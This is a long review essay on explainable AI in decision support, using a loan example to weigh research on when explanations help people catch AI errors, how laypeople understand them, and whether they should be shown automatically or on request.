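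A line through a maze proves that the AI chose the right exit if it gets there without crossing a wall, but no chart of incomes and balances can prove that a loan applicant will default. Vasconcelos et al. also gave people ideal explanations, which were sound whenever the AI was right and visibly flawed whenever it was wrong. By contrast, the chart behind a wrong "high risk" label may look just as sensible as the chart behind a right one.

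The account is also better at explaining why explanations fail to help than why they do harm. Someone who finds an explanation too much trouble should ignore it and do no worse than without it, yet explanations made people do worse on the AI's mistakes when they judged beer reviews. Vasconcelos et al. later suggested that the reviews in that experiment were too easy for an explanation to save any work, and that the arguments for the logic questions were too complicated. Both suggestions are plausible, but almost any disappointing result can be explained afterwards by a problem with either the task or the explanation. The maze studies are stronger evidence because the researchers set the difficulty of the tasks and the explanations in advance.

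### The cost of reading: an illustration

A simple inequality makes the trade-off more precise. It is an illustration and doesn't come from any of these experiments. Suppose the loan officer accepts every label unless the explanation gives her a reason to reject it. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *c* the chance that reading exposes an error when there is one, and *f* the chance that reading leads her to reject a label that was right. Each mistake costs *L*, and reading costs *k*. Reading then pays if

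(1 − *a*) · *c* · *L* > *a* · *f* · *L* + *k*

The left side is what she saves by catching errors. The right side is what she loses by rejecting correct labels, plus the cost of her time. Suppose the AI is right 80 percent of the time, reading leads her to catch half of its errors but also to reject 5 percent of its correct labels, and each mistake costs $10. Catching errors then saves 0.2 × 0.5 × 10 = $1.00, while false alarms cost 0.8 × 0.05 × 10 = $0.40. Reading is therefore worthwhile if it costs less than $0.60 of her time, which is one minute for an officer whose time is worth $36 an hour.

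The result is sensitive to the quality of the explanation and to the accuracy of the AI:

| AI accuracy | Errors exposed | False alarms | Reading pays if it costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 5% | $0.60 |
| 80% | 20% | 5% | $0.00 |
| 95% | 50% | 5% | Never pays: loses about $0.23 even if free |
| 95% | 100% | 0% | $0.50 |

With an AI that is right 95 percent of the time, an explanation that exposes half the errors makes the officer's decisions worse, even if she can read it instantly, because the AI makes so few errors that her false alarms outnumber them. Ignoring reading time, an explanation helps only if *c*/*f* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*), where *c* is the share of the AI's errors she catches, *f* is the share of its right answers she wrongly rejects, and *a* is its accuracy. The right-hand side is 4 for an AI with 80 percent accuracy and 19 for one with 95 percent. So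 as AI systems improve, explanations have to become much better at separating right answers from wrong ones to be worth reading for catching mistakes.

The officer would not know most of these numbers, and the two kinds of mistake are rarely equally harmful. The inequality also assumes that she begins by accepting every label. If an explanation leads her to accept a wrong label she would have doubted, reading it does harm that the formula omits. If she tends to reject labels that are right, an explanation may help by reassuring her. Such reassurance accounts for much of the benefit in the experiments where explanations helped.

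### Visual puzzles and law-school questions

Cohen and colleagues tested similar kinds of support on two very different tasks and got opposite results. All participants were university students with backgrounds in science and technology, and they earned money for each correct answer.

One study separated the effect of the AI's answer from that of its explanation. Twenty-seven students solved up to 16 puzzles in which they had to find the missing panel in a pattern of shapes. They first chose an answer alone, then saw the AI's answer and could change theirs, and then saw an explanation and could change their answer again. The explanation was either a few lines of text from a language model or a heatmap of the image areas that most affected the model's score.

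| Stage | Correct answers | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the AI's answer | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The improvement in accuracy came entirely from seeing the AI's answer. The explanation did not change accuracy, but it made people more confident. In an analysis of 206 puzzles where the AI disagreed with the student's first answer, students were right 33.7 percent of the time when the AI was wrong, both before and after they saw the explanation. In those cases, students' confidence in their first answer seems to have mattered more than the explanation. The least confident switched to the AI's answer 81.8 percent of the time, and the most confident 35.9 percent. With only 27 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from the explanations.

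A second experiment gave harder puzzles to 100 students in five groups of 20. The group without an AI got 24.6 percent right, and the four groups with one got between 53.5 and 60.5 percent. Scores did not differ significantly between students who saw the AI's answer alone and those who also saw a written explanation, a heatmap or a probability for each option. Students with the written explanation corrected 16.2 percent of the AI's errors, while those with the probabilities corrected 37.5 percent. The test of error correction across the four AI groups gave *p* = .055, which means that if the form of support made no difference, groups this small would still differ by at least this much about one time in eighteen. The result justifies a larger experiment but is too weak to guide a design.

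The results were different for law-school logic questions. Eighty other students, again in groups of 20, each answered ten questions with an AI that was right on six.

| What students saw | Agreement rate | Recovery rate | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
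| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Only the group that saw the language model's explanations beat the AI's own 60 percent accuracy. These students scored 24 points higher than those who saw the answer alone, with 16 points coming from accepting more correct answers and 8 from catching more errors. Students who saw only the answer rejected well over a third of the AI's correct answers, so much of the gain came from reducing underreliance. Even with the explanations, students missed more than half of the AI's errors.

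One likely reason the language model's explanations did better than the expert's is that the researchers' prompt asked for a sentence or two on each of the four options, covering what the option said and how it related to the argument. A student could compare these comments with the question on the screen and notice that another option fitted better. The expert explanations came from the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, who took the explanations of correct answers from a preparation book and wrote the arguments for the wrong options themselves. When the AI was wrong, students in that group therefore read an argument written to support the wrong answer.

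The form of the explanation may matter too. A written explanation suits a written question, but a student solving a visual puzzle has to turn "the number of triangles increases by one" back into shapes. This resembles the written routes in the maze experiment. But the puzzles and the logic questions also differed in the model that answered them, the quality of its explanations and the spread of its probabilities, and Cohen and colleagues say they can't tell which of these made the difference. The 72.5 percent is also a rough estimate, because each group had only 20 students.

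### Checking against material in view

If explanations work by making answers easy to check, they should help most when the reader has the relevant material at hand. In a fact-checking study, *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess eight claims with an AI that judged each one true or false. The AI was wrong on half of them. For each claim, participants could click once on the same screen to open two documents on which the AI had based its verdict. Some participants also saw a written explanation of the verdict, others saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and the rest saw only the verdict and a certainty figure.

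One claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as went into building it. The AI judged this false, explaining that the claim misquoted an author who had written that a badly placed windmill might never repay the energy, but a well-placed one could do so within three years. Readers can check this explanation by looking for the sentence in the original document, even if they know nothing about wind power.

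Sixty-four percent of the 208 people opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. They chose to use the AI's verdict 73.4 percent of the time when it was right and 35.7 percent when it was wrong, and otherwise asked for more research. They told right verdicts from wrong ones much better than people do in most experiments on explanations, but the explanations made no significant difference to how well they did this. The explanations did partly replace the documents, since 83 percent of people opened every document when they had no written explanation, compared with 55 to 57 percent when they had one.

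Every group had the documents, so the experiment can't establish that the evidence, rather than the explanations, helped people catch the AI's mistakes, or that it kept the explanations from misleading them, though that is the natural reading of the results. No group saw only the AI's verdict, so we don't know how well people would have done without evidence. Participants could also choose "Do more research", a cautious option that let them reject a verdict without finding the right one. Having evidence didn't guarantee that people judged it well. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and some participants took statistics as a sign that a document was reliable.

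The study's early trials support the case for evidence. When Warren and colleagues asked people to decide whether each claim was true, the volunteers concentrated on the documents and largely ignored the AI and its explanations. The researchers had to change the question and add a time limit to get people to consider the AI at all.

However, an explanation doesn't always help people catch errors even when they can see the relevant material, as the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues shows. Participants judged whether a car's asking price was reasonable, with its photos and specifications in view for at least 20 seconds. Half of them also got a written explanation of the AI's advice. Explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9 to 74.6 percent. But people corrected 37.7 percent of the AI's errors with explanations and 40.0 percent without, a difference too small to be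 meaningful. Overall accuracy rose slightly, but only because people followed an AI that was usually right.

Showing people the separate verdicts on the photos and the specifications reduced the share of errors they corrected from 41.9 to 35.8 percent. The drop came from cases where the two verdicts matched, in which corrections fell from 37.5 to 25.0 percent. When the verdicts conflicted, people corrected about 46 percent of errors whether or not they could see the conflict, even though seeing it might have served as a warning. They treated agreement as confirmation, although both verdicts came from the same language model and could share its errors.

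The participants could check whether a bumper was scratched or the mileage was low, as the explanation stated, but they couldn't tell whether those facts justified the price, which takes knowledge of the market. Mishra and colleagues draw on Fok and Weld's argument that transparency helps when people can use it to confirm or reject the answer itself. People can do that with the maze route and the misquoted sentence about windmills, but not with a summary of a car's condition.

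So the most useful support may not explain the model. Chen and Talwalkar also describe an experiment designed as a proxy for matching scientific papers to reviewers. Participants had to find the document that best matched a summary. Highlights from standard explanation methods made them more confident but made their decisions worse. In one example, the highlights missed a phrase about rising river levels, the only detail that distinguished the right article from similar ones. Other highlights marked passages that the summary and document had in common. They didn't show how the model had reached its score, but they led to better decisions than either the score alone or the standard explanations.

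The loan officer's chart falls between the maze and the used car. She can check its inputs against the file, which is how she would notice the applicant's second account, but she can't check the weights that way, because the file doesn't show whether a low balance should lower the score by 22 points. The chart would help her catch mistakes caused by wrong or missing data, especially if each bar linked to its source document. It would help little when the model draws the wrong conclusion from correct data.

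### Confidence figures and explanations

A confidence figure takes a second to read, so an explanation has to offer more than the figure does. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, explanations offered nothing more. The figure can be useful because it shows where the AI is likely to be wrong. When the researchers split each set of 50 reviews at the AI's median confidence, the AI was wrong on 7 of the 25 reviews in the less confident half and 1 of the 25 in the more confident half.

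Under the assumptions in the loan illustration, reading an explanation in the less confident half would be worthwhile if it cost less than $1.04. In the more confident half, reading one would lose $0.28 each time, even if it took no effort. People could therefore use the confidence figure to decide when to read, but they would still be exposed to the one confident mistake.

People can know where to look and still not know what is wrong. Bansal and colleagues tried an adaptive design that highlighted the words for and against the AI's answer when it was unsure, and only the words for it when it was confident. As they had hoped, people agreed with the AI less often when it was unsure, but accuracy did not rise significantly. Eighteen of the AI's 25 less confident answers were right, so distrusting them all would have done more harm than good. People needed a way to pick out the seven that were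 wrong.

Confidence figures influence people even when they carry no information. In the fact-checking experiment, the researchers chose equal numbers of correct and incorrect verdicts at high and low certainty, so the AI's certainty was unrelated to whether it was right. Participants still used its verdict 62.6 percent of the time when certainty was high and 46.5 percent when it was low. In the study by Cohen and colleagues, the language model was often very sure of wrong answers to the logic questions, and students who saw its probabilities did no better on those questions than students who saw only its answer.

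A designer can check beforehand whether a system's confidence tracks its accuracy by comparing the two on past cases. If it does, showing the confidence score is an easy way to direct attention. But the score will still steer the officer away from a confident label that rests on an out-of-date bank statement. Showing the statement's date beside the balance would give her a chance to notice the problem.

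## What makes an explanation understandable to someone without technical training?

A layperson understands an explanation if it answers their question in terms they know and they can tell what it leaves out. The last condition seems the hardest to meet, since people in the credit-card interviews misread charts and counterfactuals. The loan applicant is more likely to make such mistakes than the officer because she gets one letter and has no file to compare it with.

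### How people explain things to each other

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) surveyed more than 250 social science publications on explanation and identified four findings that he thought most AI researchers didn't know. Each has consequences for the bank's letter and the officer's screen.

Someone who asks why a thing happened usually wants to know why it happened instead of something else. Miller calls this alternative the foil. The applicant's foil is probably an approval. But if her brother got the same loan last year on a similar income, she wants to know how her case differs from his, and a sentence about the cut-off score won't help. The officer may wonder why this applicant is "high risk" when yesterday's wasn't. Designers have to guess each person's foil or let them choose it, rather than show everyone the same chart.

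People also rarely expect to hear every cause of an event, and they pick one or two from a list that may be endless. The scoring system might use forty inputs, and a letter listing all forty would make the answer hard to find. The choice of which two reasons to print determines what the applicant will think about, so it should depend on her question. If she wants to know how she differs from her brother, the relevant factors are those on which they differ, even if others had more effect on her score.

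According to Miller, people find a statistical generalisation unsatisfying unless a causal explanation comes with it. If a bank tells a loan applicant that "applicants with less than $5,000 default more often", she will still wonder why. A model trained on past loans has learned only this pattern. The bank can truthfully tell her that her balance lowered her score, but it can't use the model to explain why people with low balances default more often.

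People explain things in conversation and adjust what they say to what they think the listener already believes. A loan officer who sees an applicant frown at "default" can say "fail to repay" instead, but the designer of a letter has to guess in advance which words applicants will understand. How specific the reasons should be also depends on the situation. Respondents in *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* preferred specific facts for loan decisions. For advertisements, they preferred broader categories, such as an interest in sports, to the name of a website they had visited.

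Miller's evidence is mostly about people explaining things to people, so it can only suggest what would work in software. In an early experiment, Lim, Dey and Avrahami (2009) showed more than 200 people examples of what a context-aware system did, with various explanations, and then tested how well they understood it. Explanations of why the system had acted as it did led to better understanding and more trust. Explanations of why it had not done something else led to poorer understanding, which fits imperfectly with Miller's account that people want contrast. This may be because the participants were studying a system in general and, unlike a refused applicant, had no particular alternative in mind.

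### Four versions of the same refusal

The bank could explain the applicant's refusal with a table of feature weights:

| Factor | Effect on score |
|---|---|
| Average applicant | 65 |
| Account balance: $4,000 | −22 |
| Income: $50,000 | −6 |
| Age: 32 | +3 |
| Your score (50 needed) | 40 |

She could learn from this which facts counted and how much, and check them. For example, she might notice that the bank had missed her second account. She could not learn from the −22 how many points a higher balance would add.

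A short list of reasons is quicker to read and has no minus signs to misread: "Your account balance is too low. Your income is too low." But the list doesn't show what balance or income would be enough, or that the balance counted nearly four times as much as the income, so the reader would probably give the two reasons equal weight.

The counterfactual would be, "We would have rated you 'low risk' if your balance had been $14,000 and nothing else had been different." This gives her a figure to aim for, though not a guarantee. She could not learn from it how much her income had counted. She also could not spot the missing account, because the sentence leaves out the balance the bank used.

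The bank could also write a plain paragraph: "Our system estimated a 40 percent chance that you would repay, and we require at least 50 percent. Your balance of $4,000 lowered the estimate the most. With so little in reserve, one missed pay cheque could interrupt your repayments. Your income lowered the estimate too, but by much less." This is easy to read, keeps most of the information in the table and gives a reason that makes sense. But she couldn't tell from it that the model has no information about pay cheques and that the writer added the sentence about missing one.

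Whether a counterfactual names a change that the applicant can make depends partly on the program's formula for the "smallest" change. Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, use this one:

distance = sum over all inputs of *w* × |new value − actual value| / range

The range is the spread of values an input can take, and dividing by it makes dollars and years comparable. The weight *w* makes changes to that input count for more or less. Suppose balances range over $50,000, ages range over 60 years and every weight is 1. Raising the applicant's balance by $10,000 is a change of 10,000/50,000, or 0.20. If the model would also have accepted her at 41, that is a change of 9/60, or 0.15. Because the change in age is smaller, the program would report that she would have qualified if she had been 41, which is true but doesn't help her.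 The table of weights doesn't show this, because her age had counted slightly in her favour.

Doubling the weight on age would raise that distance to 0.30, so the program would choose the balance instead. The designer could also exclude age altogether. Either way, the applicant would no longer learn that an older person with the same finances would have got the loan, which she would want to know if she suspected discrimination.

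People seem to want a reason even when an explanation gives a hypothetical. *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026) tested sentences that begin with "even if", such as one telling a successful borrower that a request for $65,000 would also have succeeded. Participants chose the version with a supporting reason, such as a fair credit score, as more useful to the customer 69 percent of the time. This preference doesn't show that they learned more from the longer version.

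### How much to include

Designers can simplify an explanation for laypeople by leaving out parts of how the system works or by describing it less accurately. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) call an explanation sound to the extent that everything in it is true of the system, and complete to the extent that it covers the whole system. If a model weighs a person's balance against other things, "Your balance was too low" is sound but incomplete, while "We refuse everyone with less than $5,000" is unsound.

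The study's 17 participants, none with a background in computer science, listened to up to eight songs a recommender had picked for them and said after each one why they thought it had been chosen. The recommender combined 100 decision trees, which are branching series of tests on features such as tempo and loudness. The soundest explanations showed a sample of these trees. Less sound ones showed one simplified tree or a rule about a single feature. The more complete explanations added information such as an overview of the process.

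People with the soundest and most complete explanations had three of the four highest scores for understanding. The researchers had expected medium soundness and completeness to work best, but most people in that group had some of the lowest scores. The single-rule explanations damaged trust. The three lowest trust ratings came from people who had seen them, one of whom complained of "really not understanding why it keeps going back to" loudness. People who saw detail about the trees without the overview also had some of the poorest understanding.

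With four or five people in each group, a few unusually attentive listeners could have produced this pattern. The participants also spent up to two hours with a researcher who kept asking them questions, so they paid far more attention than most applicants will give a letter. Still, the complaint about loudness shows how oversimplification can fail when people notice that one factor can't account for everything and then doubt the rest. Kulesza and colleagues suggest letting people open the overview from a concrete example.

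More detail had the opposite effect on trust in an experiment reported in *How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016). The 103 participants had submitted essays for other students in their online course to grade. All of them saw their final grade. Some also read that a statistical procedure had adjusted it for harsh, lenient or inaccurate graders, and others got this explanation along with the original grades and the adjustments. They then rated the grading, and Kizilcec combined the ratings into a trust score from 0 to 6. He counted a grade as disappointing if it was more than two points below the one the student had given their own essay.

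| What students saw | Trust after a disappointing grade | Trust after other grades |
|---|---|---|
| Grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Grade and process | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Grade, process and original grades | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Explaining the grading process closed the gap in trust between disappointed students and the rest, but also showing the original grades reopened it. Kizilcec suggests that people accept a bad result more readily if they think the procedure was fair, and that the original grades either confused students or drew their attention back to the result.

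The process explanation mentioned "an expectation maximization algorithm with a prior for class grades", which few students are likely to have understood. They could understand its purpose, and that seems to have been enough to reassure them. Nobody tested whether they knew how their grade had been determined, but how well they felt they understood this was one of the four ratings in the trust score. A bank could probably reassure a rejected loan applicant in the same way, by describing its careful procedures without helping her understand why she was refused.

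The two experiments disagree less than they seem to. The fuller explanations of the songs helped people answer the researcher's repeated questions about how the recommender worked. The original grades gave disappointed students more figures to be unhappy about without answering a question they had. An applicant who wants to know whether the bank used the right balance needs to see the balance it used, even if she would be happier with an explanation that left it out.

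### Charts, rules, ranges and stories

The format of an explanation may matter little if the content is the same. Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; but Explanations Do*, asked 213 people to adjust a simulated machine to cook perfect soft-boiled eggs, with up to five attempts per egg. An AI recommended settings that were slightly wrong. The explanation, given as a bar chart, a list of rules or a short text, showed which settings to leave alone and how to adjust the others. People cooked 29 percent of their eggs perfectly without an explanation and 54 percent with one, and the results did not differ significantly between the three formats.

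Everyone first cooked three eggs without an explanation, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The explanations were also in effect instructions, and people can copy a range of numbers onto a slider as easily from a sentence as from a list. Format matters when readers have to convert the information before they can use it. The written maze routes described earlier worked worse than drawn ones because people had to turn the words back into positions.

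Changing the content of a counterfactual had more effect in one experiment on house prices. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, gave 236 people an AI's estimate for each house with no explanation, a feature-importance explanation, a single counterfactual or a counterfactual with ranges. For a loan application, a counterfactual with ranges might show the range of balances and incomes that would qualify the applicant. Only people who saw ranges estimated the true prices significantly better than people given no explanation, but they did not do significantly better than people who saw the other two kinds of explanation.

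Röber and colleagues treat these better estimates as a sign that people understood the model. But when participants had to predict the AI's estimate for a house without seeing it, none of the explanations helped. People who had seen ranges were also more willing to let the AI decide for them, and the AI's estimates tended to be more accurate than their own, so they may have done better because they stayed closer to its figures. A range still has a practical advantage for an applicant, because it doesn't suggest that only one exact balance will do.

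There is only thin evidence that stories make explanations more accessible, though the idea is popular. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *From the Task Boundaries of Narrative Text to Structural Anchoring, Uncertainty Triggers*, gave 240 people diagrams of cause and effect, for example between private tutoring and exam results. Half read a direct description of the diagram, and half read a story with characters that contained the same facts. In the main analysis, the odds of a correct answer were 1.55 times as high with the story, but the data were compatible with anything from 0.34 to 7.10 times, so the story could have helped or hurt. A second form of analysis found a benefit. The story clearly made people feel more present in the situation.

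When Deng and colleagues let 24 other people use all the materials freely, they started with the diagram and the numbers. They turned to the text when they were unsure which way an effect ran, didn't know how it came about, or saw several competing paths. The study was about diagrams, not AI decisions, but the loan applicant might read her table and paragraph the same way, turning to the paragraph only for the row that puzzles her.

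### Feeling that one understands

Kölmel and colleagues tested whether people understand a system better when they can experiment with it. In their study, 64 students of technical subjects spent half an hour exploring counterfactuals for a model. Its inputs were labelled only A to E so that the students couldn't guess the answers from general knowledge. All of them could generate as many counterfactuals as they liked. One group used sliders to control the settings that determined which inputs could change, a second group had fixed settings, and for a third the program varied the settings at random.

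| | Fixed | Random | User's control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested understanding (out of 10) | 7.73 | 7.67 | 7.43 |
| Felt understanding (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 3.52 | 3.05 |
| Frustration (higher is worse) | 9.27 | 7.90 | 12.76 |

Students with sliders explored about twice as much as those with fixed settings. They learned no more, felt that they understood less and were more frustrated. The model was simple and everyone scored fairly well, so sliders might help more with a complicated model. But these were technical students, and a loan applicant would probably find the sliders even harder.

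The table also shows that felt understanding is a poor measure, because it differed clearly between groups whose tested understanding was about the same. If the researchers had only asked people whether they understood, they would have concluded that fixed settings taught them more. Kölmel and colleagues suggest that an "illusion of explanatory depth", people's tendency to overestimate how well they understand complicated things, played a role. The students with sliders may have come across more signs of what they didn't know.

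Understanding can be tested by having people use what they have learned. Kölmel and colleagues asked people which inputs affected the result, what the model would decide in new cases and which change would reverse a decision. Xuan and colleagues added questions that the explanation could not answer. In their online study of credit scores, with 316 participants, every question included the option "cannot tell from this explanation". People who saw only a feature-importance chart with a short note got 67.6 percent of the answerable questions right, but they recognised only 28.7 percent of the unanswerable ones, such as whether a higher value for one factor would raise the score.

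Giving people more explanations doesn't necessarily correct such mistakes. In the researchers' earlier interviews, nine people saw a feature-importance chart, a counterfactual and a set of curves together. The three explanations combined answered every question, but participants tended to settle on their favorite and use it for everything, treating the others as confirmation or ignoring them.

Xuan and colleagues built a chatbot that first points out when the explanatory chart on the screen can't answer a question, and why, and then offers an explanation that can. People who had practised with it later recognised 65.7 percent of the unanswerable questions about the chart without its help, compared with 49.7 percent for people who had used a version that only pointed out the limits. They also got more of the answerable questions right, so they had not simply learned to choose "cannot tell"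 more often. Yet they did not rate the chart as significantly easier to understand than people who had never used the chatbot did, so such ratings alone would not have shown the improvement.

The bank could test its letters in the same way. It could ask readers of the counterfactual what balance would have been enough, which fact counted most, and whether $14,000 would be enough for the applicant's brother. Readers can answer only the first question from the counterfactual, so anyone who answers all three has misunderstood it.

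### Turning technical explanations into prose

Large language models make it easy to turn a table of weights into a paragraph. In *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026) argue that this should change what explanations are for. A doctor who sees that kidney function added 0.15 to a recommendation still doesn't know whether the recommendation makes clinical sense. They propose explanations that draw on professional knowledge and the patient's circumstances and, where appropriate, give priority to being plausible in context over describing the algorithm in full. They base the proposal on theory and on interviews with six nursing staff and six AI experts. They acknowledge that keeping such explanations faithful to the model is an open problem.

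The applicant's paragraph has this problem. The sentence about a missed pay cheque gives the kind of causal reason that Miller found people want, but it is the only sentence with no basis in the table. It would sound just as sensible if the balance were wrong because the bank had missed an account. Chakraborty and colleagues cite earlier work in which putting image explanations into words made them seem more helpful but less faithful.

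The safest method uses no language model. *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (2026) calculates each input's contribution, sorts the inputs by whether they raised or lowered the output, and turns each one into words by fixed rules. The wording may be stiff, but it can't include a detail such as a pay cheque unless someone wrote it into the rules. Chakraborty and colleagues used a language model but confined it to a two-sentence template and checked its output by hand, which would be difficult for a bank that sends thousands of letters.

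In the chatbot that Xuan and colleagues built, the language model interprets the question and chooses an explanation method, and ordinary software then calculates the figures. This keeps the model from inventing figures, but the model still writes the reply, so it could describe a correct number wrongly. For instance, it could present −22 as the number of points the applicant would regain by saving more.

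Deng and colleagues check the text itself, using a program that lists every approved fact, generates the description or story from that list, and then applies fixed rules to look for wrong names, numbers and directions, missing facts and unsupported causal claims. Researchers then read whatever passes. In the applicant's paragraph, this check should approve the score, the cut-off, the balance and the income, and flag the sentence about the pay cheque. The bank could then delete that sentence, or keep it and make clear that it is the bank's own reason for caring about savings and did not come from the model.

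## Should an explanation appear automatically, on request or only in some cases?

An explanation should appear automatically if people can understand it at a glance, and on request if it takes longer to read. Researchers gave roughly this advice in 1999, and later experiments fit it fairly well. Showing explanations only when the AI is unsure can save a lot of time, but it gives people no help when the AI is confident and wrong.

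### On request

MYCIN, the first well-known AI system to explain its reasoning, did so only on request. Researchers at Stanford University developed it in the 1970s to advise doctors on bacterial infections, using several hundred if-then rules. When the program asked about a patient, the doctor could type a command instead of an answer. WHY displayed the rule that required the information, and typing it again displayed the rule that needed the first rule's conclusion. HOW displayed the rules the program had used to reach a conclusion. These explanations were almost guaranteed to be faithful because the program ran on the same rules it displayed, whereas a modern scoring model has no such rules to display.

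*The Use and Effects of Knowledge-Based System Explanations* credits MYCIN with introducing computer-based explanations to AI. Developers then assumed that every knowledge-based system needed them, although nobody had a theory of why people would use explanations.

In *Explanations from intelligent systems*, Gregor and Benbasat (1999) reviewed earlier experiments and theorized that people read an explanation only when they expect the benefit to outweigh the effort. By their account, people look for one when something seems wrong, when they want to learn, or when they need a particular fact to do their part of the work. If getting it takes too much effort, they do without. Bunt and colleagues later heard much the same from users of everyday software.

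Gregor and Benbasat therefore advised that a system show its explanation automatically if it can do so fairly unobtrusively, and otherwise put it behind a link. The explanation should be about the case at hand. They also recommended that explanations follow the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument, in which a claim rests on facts and on a reason why those facts support it. For the loan applicant, the claim is "high risk", the fact is her $4,000 balance, and the reason is that people with small reserves miss more payments. Gregor and Benbasat expected such explanations to be more persuasive and to increase trust and agreement. Their advice to use this model now looks poor, because a more persuasive argument for a wrong label makes the officer's decision worse.

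People also differ in how readily they ask. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024), 142 people chose the better of two exercise plans for a series of fictitious people. On some questions they could click to see the AI's suggestion and the reason for it. Participants who scored low on "need for cognition" clicked 21 percent of the time, and those who scored high clicked 52 percent. Need for cognition is how inclined someone is to take on demanding thinking that nobody requires of them. The same click also revealed the AI's suggestion, so interest in the reason alone may have been even lower. A bank that explains only on request would mostly reach officers who already like to think things through.

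Someone who wants an explanation must also know what to ask. In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot that answers questions about schedules. In a pilot study, people without technical training often struggled to phrase questions, so they used the explanations less than the researchers had intended and asked only a narrow range of questions. The researchers then added buttons with up to three suggested questions.

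In the main study, 131 people planned a family's afternoon, trying to fit in the most valuable activities when there wasn't time for all of them. Chatbot users took 61.7 percent of their questions from the suggested-question buttons. They scored an average of 20.8 out of 27 points, about the same as the 20.5 scored by people who chose questions from a fixed menu, though they rated their explanations as more helpful. Suggested questions make asking easier, but they also let the designer partly decide what users ask. A loan officer who sees a button for "How old is this balance?" will check something different from one who sees "What lowered the score most?"

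### Dashboards and chats

In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, researchers at Delft University of Technology compared ways of asking for explanations. They had 306 people each judge ten loan applications with an AI that was right on seven. Participants gave their own verdict, saw the AI's, and could then change their minds. One group got no explanation. Another had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation under separate tabs, including feature importance, a counterfactual and a tool for trying out different values. Three more groups got the same explanations through a chat. The first chose from scripted options. For the second, the script also steered them towards the three factors they had named as most important. The third could type anything to a large language model.

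| How people reached explanations | Final accuracy | Switched to the AI's answer when only the AI was right | Kept their own answer when only they were right | Average length of session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 62% | 35% | 57% | 22 minutes |
| Dashboard | 65% | 50% | 29% | 34 minutes |
| Scripted chat | 67% | 60% | 23% | 52 minutes |
| Chat steered to their own factors | 64% | 52% | 26% | 45 minutes |
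| Language-model chat | 63% | 48% | 11% | 62 minutes |

Every form of access to explanations made people much more likely to give up a right answer when the AI was wrong. This effect was strongest with the language-model chat, whose users were also the worst at naming the factors that counted most in the model. Chat sessions lasted 23 to 40 minutes longer than sessions without explanations, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

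People had to look at two kinds of explanation before they could move on, so the chats were not purely on demand. The researchers also added the language-model group as a follow-up. Even so, the results count against the idea that people who choose their own explanations will use them critically. Participants could ask what would have changed the result or test other values, but most were still more convinced by wrong advice afterward.

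### With every output

A designer who shows an explanation with every output still has to decide whether it should appear before or after the output. Chen, Liao and Sundar (2024), in *When to Explain?*, showed 303 people explanations before the AI's output, after it or both, with an AI that was either biased or unbiased. Explaining beforehand seemed most valuable when the AI was biased, and explaining afterwards when it wasn't. People who got both explanations felt most confident that they trusted the AI to the right degree, though some of the content was redundant.

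This is hard to turn into a design rule, because a bank that knew its system was biased should fix the system rather than move the explanation. The outcomes were also self-reported, and people can feel that their trust is well judged while still accepting wrong answers or rejecting right ones.

The position of an explanation may affect how independently people think. In the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, the AI's highlights appeared in the text of the review, and participants more often described using its answer as a starting point than as a check. For the logic questions, the AI's answer and argument appeared in a separate pane to the right, and more people worked out their own answer first. The tasks also differed, so the layout may not be the reason. Bansal and colleagues suggest withholding the AI's advice until the person has answered, but point out that this would lose some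 of the speed that makes the advice attractive.

Long, unrequested explanations can make people feel that a decision is less their own. In *The Transparency Paradox* (Margondai, Willox and colleagues, 2026), 557 students, mostly of business, read about ten workplace decisions, such as whom to hire, each with a recommendation from an AI. Half saw a brief recommendation and half saw one with six to eight bullet points of reasons. They rated statements such as "I would feel this decision is MY decision" on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.84 with the brief version and 3.73 with the detailed one.

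The difference was small, and it was statistically significant in only two of the six scenarios when the researchers tested each one separately. Students who scored high on openness to experience, a measure of curiosity and imagination, felt slightly more ownership with the detailed version. The researchers didn't measure how good the decisions were. It may also be reasonable to feel less ownership of a decision when someone else has already supplied eight reasons for it. Margondai and colleagues recommend showing short summaries by default and letting users choose how much more to see, but they didn't test that design.

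### A short version first

The best-known argument for showing explanations in layers comes from *Progressive Disclosure* (Springer and Whittaker, 2018), a study of a program that rates the mood of a piece of writing. Springer and Whittaker asked people to write at least 100 words about a recent emotional experience while a meter showed the rating, from negative to positive. One version showed only the meter. The other also coloured each word as people typed, according to whether it raised or lowered the rating.

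In the first study, 74 people tried both versions. Beforehand, they expected the version with coloured words to be more accurate. Afterwards, half preferred it and half preferred the plain meter. Thirteen people complained that the colours were distracting, and one said they would have minded less if they could turn them off. A standard questionnaire on mental workload showed no difference between the versions, so the colours may have been more irritating than tiring.

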